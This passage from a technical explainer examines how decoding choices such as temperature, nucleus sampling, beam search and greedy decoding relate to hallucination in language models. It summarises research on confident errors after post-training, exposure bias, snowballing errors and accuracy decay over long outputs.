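In top-k sampling, $S$ contains the $k$ most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, $S$ is the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $c$. At a temperature of 1, both $k = 2$ and $c = 0.9$ would drop "Melbourne" and leave "Canberra" with a probability of 0.73 and "Sydney" with 0.27. The two methods can differ more when the distribution has a different shape. After "Barack", for example, a single token may have 99% of the probability. A nucleus with $c = 0.9$ then contains only that token, while top-k with $k = 40$ also keeps 39 tokens that make little sense.

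### Why improbable tokens are less reliable

Any particular rare continuation appears only a few times in the training data, if at all, so a model's estimate of its tiny probability can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The training loss does little to correct this. Giving 1% of the probability to tokens that could never come next adds only about 0.01 to the loss, while giving a probability of one in a billion to a token that does come next adds about 20.7. Training therefore favors leaving a little probability on almost every token.

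The small probabilities of nonsensical tokens add up. If 10,000 such tokens each have a logit 15 below that of the one sensible token, together they get 0.3% of the probability at a temperature of 1. An answer of 200 tokens then has a 46% chance of containing at least one of them. At a temperature of 2, the nonsensical tokens get 85% of the probability. Sampling from a nucleus with $c = 0.9$, computed at a temperature of 1, would exclude them all.

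Truncation cannot remove a wrong token that is among the most probable. It also makes no difference when the model is guessing among 365 equally likely birthdays. Nucleus sampling would keep 329 of the dates, and the chance of drawing the right one would still be 1 in 365.

Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in 2019 to avoid repetitive, degenerate text without sampling from what they called the unreliable tail of the distribution. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) credits them with first attributing such text to greedy decoding.

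Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that using the same amount of randomness throughout a sentence harms factuality. A sentence can begin in many acceptable ways, but its later words often have to state a particular fact. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, lowers the threshold with each token $t$ and resets it at the start of the next sentence:

$$c_t = \max(\omega,\; c\,\lambda^{t-1})$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the rate of decay and $\omega$ is a floor. Suppose that $c$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.9, $\omega$ is 0.3, and the model writes the whole sentence about Australia. If each word is one token, the city is the sixth token and the threshold has fallen to 0.53. "Canberra", with a probability of 0.67, is then the only token in the nucleus, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.9 would also include "Sydney". Lee and colleagues reported better factuality than with ordinary nucleus sampling at similar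 text quality. But if "Sydney" were the most probable token, their method would select it every time.

### Fewer repetitions, more inventions

Ivgi and colleagues measured the trade-off between repetition and hallucination in older open models. They wrote 95 questions that each have a short list of correct answers, and prompted the models for more items than exist. For example, one prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They counted an item as correct or hallucinated when it first appeared and as a repetition after that.

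With greedy decoding, a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model usually listed correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated itself. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature, the lists contained fewer repetitions but more hallucinations and fewer correct items. The same pattern appeared in other models and with nucleus sampling.

The prompts exaggerate the rise in hallucinations. Only five entries in a list of 25 colours can be right, so a model that repeats itself less has to fill more of the list with wrong entries. This is still worse for the reader, because a repeated item is obvious and an invented one may not be. The loss of correct items is clearer evidence that randomness causes selection errors.

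The models also invented facts when there was no randomness in choosing the next token. When Ivgi and colleagues asked Pythia models about fictitious people and used greedy decoding, none of the models abstained, and hallucinations made up about 15% of the answers from models with under a billion parameters and over 30% of those from larger ones.

### Confident errors under greedy decoding

Random sampling does not seem to be the main cause of confident errors, because greedy decoding does not make them rare. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding throughout their main comparison and found thousands of confident errors. They gave 22,267 short factual questions to five base models and to the post-trained version of each. They took 12,509 of the questions from PopQA, a set built from Wikidata facts, and 9,758 from TriviaQA.

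They measured confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens by the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A confident error is a wrong answer with $\bar p$ of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of them and confirmed 493 as factual errors. The "wrong share" in the table is the number of confident errors divided by all confident answers, calculated from the published counts.

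| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share, base | Wrong share, post-trained | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 57.7% | 47.6% |
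| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 51.0% | 43.4% |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The post-trained models gave more confident answers, both correct and incorrect, but the share that were incorrect rose sharply, so confidence became a less reliable sign of correctness. The answers were produced by greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, so all of these errors came from the model and not from random sampling.

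The post-trained models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate, but this explains little of the increase in confident errors. Mistral-7B's total wrong answers rose by 22%, while its confident errors rose fourteenfold.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. In a breakdown by question set, accuracy rises after post-training, for example from 28.5% to 38.2% for Mistral-7B on PopQA. In another table, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. All versions show at least a tenfold increase when the post-trained models receive questions in their usual chat format.

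The chat format itself accounts for much of the rise. Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models a bare "Q:" and "A:" prompt.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the parameters account for most of the increase. Yet dropping the chat format removed 47% to 83% of the confident errors. The parameter changes don't fully explain the remaining difference either, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the bare prompt had none.

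Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Its answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after training on example replies, 621 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

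### How preference training widens the gap

The training on pairs used direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how much more strongly the model favors the better reply than it did before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which gets smaller as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The loss therefore always falls a little further if the model widens the gap, even when it has no knowledge that would support one reply over the other. This is a separate pressure from the grading rules that reward guessing, which affect whether a model answers at all.

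The formula applies to pairs seen in training, so it does not prove that the model will become overconfident on new questions. To test that, Huang and colleagues trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further on 3,000 preference pairs, with and without a limit on the gap. After eight passes through the data, the model trained without the limit made 2,409 confident errors, and the one trained with it made 1,559. After one pass the counts were 1,630 and 1,591, so the limit matters mainly when preference training is long.

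### Sampling the confident errors again

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models and sampled ten new answers to each question. The table shows how often the same error recurred and how often the right answer appeared.

| Temperature | Same error, Mistral-7B | Same error, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Mistral-7B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
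| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

The recurrence rates at a temperature of 1 look too low. A three-token answer with $\bar p = 0.95$ has a joint probability of 0.86, so new samples should reproduce it at least 86% of the time. The answers may have been longer, or an error may have counted as recurring only if all ten samples agreed. In either case, more randomness mostly replaced one wrong answer with another.

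The logits help to explain why. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the logit for the right answer's first token was on average 9.8 lower than the wrong token's. A gap of that size makes the right token about 18,000 times less probable than the wrong one at a temperature of 1, and still about 130 times less probable at 2. The right token's median rank was 42nd on the obscure facts in PopQA and sixth on TriviaQA, so for better-known facts the model often did have some association with the right answer.

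Stable errors are also hard to detect by checking whether repeated samples agree. For confident answers, such checks scored 0.535 on Mistral-7B and 0.516 on Qwen3-8B, barely better than chance. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that sampling at a higher temperature made samples agree less often but did not consistently improve the detection of hallucinations, because some of the added variation was unrelated to hallucination.

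Huang and colleagues also tried to remove the confident errors without retraining, and required each method to preserve at least 97% of the confident correct answers. Abstaining when five samples disagreed removed 1.5% to 6.3% of the errors, depending on the model. Refusing to answer above a tuned entropy threshold removed 4.8% to 8.3%. These figures overstate the methods' effect, because simply running Mistral-7B again with greedy decoding removed 3.7%.

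Methods that removed more confident errors also removed many right answers. Telling Qwen3-8B to say "I do not know" when unsure removed 74.8% of its confident errors but preserved only 65.2% of its right answers. Asking the DPO version of Tülu 3 to review its answers removed 99.5% of such errors and almost all of the right answers.

All the models in the main comparison have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they gave short answers without long reasoning. The results show that confident errors can occur without randomness, but not how common they are in the largest current models.

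### What happens when only the temperature changes

Researchers have also tested newer models and other tasks, varying only the temperature. In most of these tests, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 makes little difference.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about Wikipedia passages and about copies with invented names and numbers. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 91.0% on the originals and from 88.8% to 88.1% on the copies. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 0.9 points on the originals and 1.2 points on the copies.

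The effect was equally small when models had to rely on memory. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers differed by at most 0.46 percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 1. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave a complete answer to 15.8% of the questions at 0 and 16.0% at 1, so sampling did not cause the poor recall. This agrees with the stable hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues found on HalluHard.

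These flat results reveal something about the underlying distributions. Suppose a model splits its probability among three answers as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and is calibrated. Greedy decoding would be right 67% of the time. Random sampling would be right in

$$0.67^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.51$$

or 51% of cases, a loss of 16 points. A change of about one point means that such splits are rare or that gains and losses nearly cancel out. Accuracy also stays flat if the model puts almost everything on one answer, as in Huang and colleagues' confident errors, or spreads its probability evenly, as with unknown birthdays. Models that reason first may also reach the same answer through differently worded working.

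Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores for similarity to the reference answer moved by only 0.01 to 0.02 across the temperature range, but Falcon-7B, an older model, dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that accuracy fell with rising temperature in every model tested, and that some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. But it tested only questions that the model had already answered correctly, which excluded any wrong answers that sampling might have corrected, so accuracy could not rise.

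The largest of these sweeps suggests that such rescues happen. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models at four temperatures, with eight runs for each setting. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

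A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases. For most models, however, higher temperatures reduced the rate of invented answers, possibly because abstention was often the second most probable reply. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to an invented name and 40% to "not in the documents", greedy decoding produces the invented name every time, while random sampling produces it only 60% of the time. When abstention is the more probable reply, random sampling produces more invented answers than greedy decoding. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, invented answers to 6.4% of these questions at a temperature of 0 and to 8.4% at 0.7 on one type of hardware.

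Temperature mattered less than other factors in Roig's tests. Changing it shifted the overall accuracy of six models by 1.3 to 3.6 points, while the most and least accurate of all the models tested were 72 points apart. Lengthening the documents from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens nearly tripled the rate of fabrication.

### Long outputs

Long outputs give random sampling more chances to pick a bad token. A 30,000-word novel has about 40,000 tokens, so if nonsensical tokens had 0.3% of the probability, as in the earlier example, it would contain about 120 of them. A single bad token can also influence everything the model writes after it.

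With greedy decoding, a model can get stuck in a loop when generating long outputs. In Roig's tests, endless output was up to 48 times as common at a temperature of 0 as at 1. This kind of repetition led Holtzman and colleagues to propose nucleus sampling, and it still affects some recent models.

There is little direct evidence on hallucination in long outputs. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote whole personal documents. An automatic check found an average of 2.48 hallucinations per document at a temperature of 0 and 1.80 at 1. The counts imply only 25 documents per setting, and the standard deviations were larger than the averages, so the lower average at 1 may well be due to chance.

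*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) includes a test in which models try to retrieve 16 planted items from texts of up to a million tokens. The compared curves coincide at a temperature of 1, so the paper attributes gaps at the other setting to temperature. However, failing to retrieve an item is not necessarily a hallucination, and the flat results at ordinary temperatures come mostly from short answers.

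### Which errors depend on sampling

Whether sampling causes an error depends on how the model divides its probability among complete answers. The examples below use made-up probabilities and ignore differences in phrasing.

| Probability of the answers | Greedy decoding | Random sampling at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 67%, wrong answers 33% | Always right | Wrong one time in three |
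| One wrong answer 67%, right answer 24% | Always wrong | Right about one time in four |
| 365 dates with equal probability | Almost always wrong | Almost always wrong |
| One wrong answer 99% | Always wrong | Wrong at least 99% of the time |

Only the first case is a selection error, and lowering the temperature reduces it. This case includes the items that Pythia got right at lower temperatures but wrong at higher ones, and most of the faulty image descriptions that greedy decoding avoided. In the second case, lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. In the third, the model never learned the fact, and sampling again usually produces a different false date. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted are similar to the fourth case.

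Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from industrial practice in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. They expect a low temperature to make answers more repeatable but not to prevent errors from missing or wrong associations in the model, so they do not use it as a remedy for hallucination. Repeatability can mislead a user who asks the same question twice, because a wrong answer will usually come back unchanged at a low temperature.

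## Searching for the most probable text, and building on earlier mistakes

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose an answer begins with "The" (60%) or "In" (40%). The most probable continuation after "The" has a probability of 30%, while the most probable one after "In" has 90%. Greedy decoding chooses "The" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, although an answer beginning with "In" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If missing more probable answers causes many hallucinations, a more thorough search should reduce them.

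The usual method is beam search, which keeps a list of partial texts. At each step it extends every text on the list with every possible token and keeps the $n$ most probable results, where $n$ is the beam size. It stops when the most probable text on the list ends with the end-of-text token. A beam size of 1 is the same as greedy decoding. In the example, a beam size of 2 keeps both openings and finds the better answer. Beam search can still miss the most probable text if it drops that text's opening early.

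### The empty translation

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds the most probable output. Because every added token lowers a text's probability, the search can discard a partial text and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete text found so far. They ran this search on a transformer translating 2,169 English news sentences into German.

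| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search gave usable translations only because it failed to find the empty ones. When the beam size was raised from 10 to 100, the search still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences, and translation quality fell because the output became too short.

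If each of the 40 tokens in a good translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of only about 0.00013. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 at the first position, the empty translation is more than seven times as probable as the good one. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the empty translation was almost always the most probable output.

Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because the search then often chose ones only slightly longer. A common remedy is to divide the log probability by the length of the text. With that change, exact search produced translations of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search without the change. A larger and better model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of the sentences.

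The experiment shows that finding more probable text does not reliably produce better text. An empty translation is useless, but it isn't a hallucination, since it states nothing.

### One wording against many

Stahlberg and Byrne attribute the empty translations to the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute much of the problem to searching for the single most probable output (the mode). They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from systems that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For Nepali and Sinhala texts outside the training domain, these samples together covered less than 1% of the model's probability on average, and they included the beam search output for only 5% to 8% of sentences.

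Empty translations were also rare. Depending on the system and text, 3% to 33% of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 random samples, and those sentences had about 1.2 on average. The mode can thus be as unrepresentative as 100 heads from the biased coin described earlier. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and how to use this kind of search despite them.

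The same thing can happen with a factual question. Suppose a model has ten ways of saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but only one way of giving each wrong answer.

| Answer | Wordings | Probability of each wording | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 10 | 6% | 60% |
| Sydney | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 15% | 15% |

A perfect search for the most probable text returns the wrong answer, "Sydney", every time, while a single random sample is right 60% of the time. The distribution is sound, so the error comes from how the text is selected, and a better search makes that error more likely.

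Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which looks for the output that agrees best with the others. It draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and picks the candidate $h$ with the highest average similarity $u$ to them:

$$y^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\bigl(y^{(s)}, h\bigr)$$

If $u$ is 1 when two answers name the same city and 0 otherwise, any wording of "Canberra" scores about 0.6 and any wording of "Sydney" about 0.25. In Eikema and Aziz's translation tests, with 30 samples per sentence, the method did better than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala overall but worse for German news. The method would also fail on a question where a wrong answer has the highest total probability, as with the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted.

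### Training on true text, generating from the model's own

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the preceding human-written text (which may contain false statements), even if its own last prediction was wrong. When the model generates an answer, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

A model's own mistake can therefore act as an unfamiliar input. A translation system learns from correct translations, so its training data almost never pairs a source sentence with the first half of a wrong translation. Once the system has written a wrong opening, it has to continue from such a pairing, which is a covariate shift caused by its own output.

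The argument is weaker for a general language model, because its training text from the web includes many false statements and what follows them. But people who write a false sentence seldom retract it in the next one, so a plausible continuation will often support it. A model can build on its mistake either because the context is unfamiliar or because it has learned how such text usually continues.

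### How fast errors can multiply

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to drive or play a game by copying an expert, faces the same mismatch. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how errors can multiply. Suppose the program errs with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert encounters. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of additional mistakes is then at most

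$$T^2 \epsilon$$

In the worst case, the first mistake leads the program to unfamiliar inputs and every later step goes wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then leads to $T - t + 1$ mistakes in total, counting itself. If each step carries the same risk, the expected total is at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, and it approaches $T^2\epsilon$ if the risk is concentrated at the start. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, equal risk at each step gives about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not cause later ones.

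The bound is an upper limit, with $\epsilon$ measured only in the expert's situations and no assumption that the program ever recovers from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also prove a more favorable result for a program whose error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it creates itself. If one mistake adds at most $u$ to the later cost, the total additional cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. When the program can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the additional cost grows only in proportion to length. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to achieve this by asking the expert what to do in situations the program has reached itself.

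Whether quadratic growth is avoidable depends on further assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids it, even one that can question the expert. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with the usual log loss gives linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the program uses the same parameters at every step, and some setting of those parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Transformers share parameters across steps, but human writers are less predictable than that expert, and for unpredictable experts the growth can still be quadratic unless mistakes are recoverable.

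No finite network is likely to reproduce the distribution of all web text exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when a model cannot represent the true distribution, next-token training may choose parameters whose error grows with the length of the output, even though other parameters would do well at every length. They prove that no objective that only adds up a loss for each token can avoid this in general. If the model can represent the true distribution, however, its expected quality approaches that of the training text as the data grow, regardless of output length.

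Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how errors accumulated when a small GPT-2 model continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution. Accumulated error grew faster than length, at a rate they describe as near-quadratic. But it was only 39% higher with random sampling, 61% higher with greedy decoding and 70% higher with beam search than if earlier errors had not led to later ones. In the worst case, the error would have been multiplied by the number of tokens, which is in the hundreds. The error they measured is a difference between two models' probabilities, and a text can differ from what the stand-in would write without containing a falsehood.

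### Changing the training objective

Wang and Sennrich tied exposure bias directly to hallucination in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They took German-English systems trained on medical texts and continued the training with a different objective, minimum risk training. For each source sentence $x$, the system produces four translations $\tilde y$ of its own. Training then lowers the expected loss

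$$\sum_{\tilde y} \tilde P(\tilde y \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far each translation is from the human one, $y$, and $\tilde P$ rescales the probabilities of the four so that they sum to one. The system thus learns from text that it has written itself.

After the new training, hallucinations on texts from unfamiliar domains fell from 35% to 29% of translations in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. A German sentence meaning "We found him" was translated as "Do not pass it" before the training and as "We have found it" afterwards. Quality on medical texts did not improve consistently, which would be expected if exposure bias does the most harm when the first words are likely to be wrong.

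Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities of correct translations with those of unrelated medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar texts, the original system clearly favored the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave both sentences' tokens about the same probability, so a translation that started wrong incurred little further penalty. The new training widened the gap between the two probabilities.

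This explains why a wider search can increase hallucinations. A fluent but unrelated sentence loses probability only at the start, and a large beam is more likely to keep it as a candidate until its total probability catches up with that of the other candidates.

| Beam size | Hallucinations, usual training | Hallucinations, minimum risk training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
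| 50 | 39% | 32% |

Changing the training objective gives stronger evidence than a correlation, but here the system was both trained on its own output and scored on whole translations instead of single tokens. Either change could have made it rely more on the source sentence. At least three quarters of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at most a partial cause, unless the new training removed only part of the bias.

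### Defending a wrong first answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found that chat models would support a wrong answer with claims that they rejected elsewhere. For example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, asking whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities. Both models they tested nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", though such questions generally take several steps to answer, and those steps may not fit in the calculation for a single token. When that answer is false, it stays in the context, and the explanation follows from it.

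| Model | Wrong answers | False supporting claims recognised separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 60.1% | 67.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 3.9% |

The models used greedy decoding, and raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 changed little. Prompting them to reason before answering helped far more, which supports the idea that committing to an answer early caused many of the false explanations. However, it also gave the models more computation before they answered, so the test does not isolate the effect of early commitment. Errors could still spread through the reasoning. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that the model could identify as false when presented with it separately.

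The recognition rates may overstate how well the models recognise their mistakes. All the numbers in the first set were prime, so the right reply to questions such as "Is it divisible by 13?" was always "no", and a model that tends to reply "no" to such questions would score well. Asking about true factors of other numbers would have been a useful control. The error rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because every question within a set had the same right answer, and a model biased towards the other answer would get most of the set wrong.

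Missing knowledge does not explain the hallucinated factorisation. In Sun and colleagues' terms, wrong text already in the context strengthens the association with further wrong text, just as mentioning *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely.

### Must accuracy decay with length?

A well-known argument holds that any model that writes one token at a time will fail on long outputs. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, link it to a slide from March 2023 in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun called such models "doomed". If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and there is no way back, the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

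$$(1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, this is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.004%.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on $e$ staying the same as models improve. Accuracy falls to one half after $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$ tokens, which is 69 tokens for $e = 0.01$ and 693 for $e = 0.001$. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step let models complete much longer tasks.

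It is also easy to overestimate $e$. The total probability that the model gives to tokens it didn't choose overstates $e$, because many of those tokens would also lead to a correct answer. The risk of error also varies between tokens. In a paragraph about a botanist, the year of birth can easily be wrong, while "the" and "was" seldom make a sentence false. If only 5 of the paragraph's 200 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the rest have none, the paragraph is entirely correct about 95% of the time.

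Errors are not independent either. Suppose that one answer in ten is about a subject on which the model is unreliable and has an error rate of 10% per token, while the others have no errors. The average rate is still 1%, but 90% of the answers are fully correct, compared with 13% under independence. Snowballing has a similar effect because it adds errors to answers that were already wrong, which raises the average error rate without reducing the number of fully correct answers.

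The assumption that matters most is that there is no recovery. Suppose the model leaves the right track with probability $e$ at each step and, when off it, returns with probability $r$. The probability of being on track after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this levels off at about 91%. If $r$ is zero, the formula reduces to $(1-e)^n$, which decays to zero. Recovery in this sense requires the model to fix the mistake before the final answer or correct it openly. The first half of a text may still mislead a reader even if the second half contradicts it.

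### Models that reason before they answer

Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a task that requires neither planning nor outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

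The error rate per turn rose as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with only right answers in the history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the history contained no errors, but still did worse when it did.

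This is good evidence that a model's own mistakes cause more mistakes, because the experiment varied the mistakes and held the length fixed. In this respect, the models did worse than the formula with a constant $e$ predicts.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have worked independently of the errors rather than finding and correcting them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the text plausibly, and because the software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers only partly fixed the problem.

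Reasoning also lengthened the calculations that models could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the decay formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps corresponds to an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step, and each step probably took several tokens. An $e$ of 0.01 per token was therefore far too high for this model and task by 2025. The result does not carry over directly to recalling facts, because the prompt contained everything the models needed.

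### Errors carried across a conversation

HalluHard's follow-up questions test factual accuracy when a model can see its own earlier answers. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines. Rates fell on coding tasks, which the researchers attribute to requests narrowing from building a program to fixing one function.

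Fan and colleagues argue that models condition on their earlier mistakes. To support this, they counted how many of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later.

| Model | Repeated, without reasoning | Repeated, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.3% | 3.7% |

Most wrong references did not reappear, so direct repetition probably explains only part of the rise. A false reference can also influence later text without being repeated. But follow-up questions on research or law may ask for finer details, which would raise the error rate even after a perfect first answer. The error rate fell in coding, which shows how much the content of later questions can matter. Replacing the first answer with a corrected one and asking the same follow-up questions, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running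 totals, would separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of the questions themselves.

Reasoning removed the effect of wrong totals, but it did not remove repeated references. It also had an uneven effect on the overall hallucination rate for legal questions. GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. More effort also produced longer answers with more references, which meant more claims that could be wrong.

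The difference is likely because a model can recompute a total from numbers in the prompt, but without search it can check a court ruling only against its own memory. If that memory is wrong or missing, $r$ stays close to zero however long the model reasons. Snowballed claims such as 13 × 745 = 9677 are easier to repair because the model can redo the multiplication.
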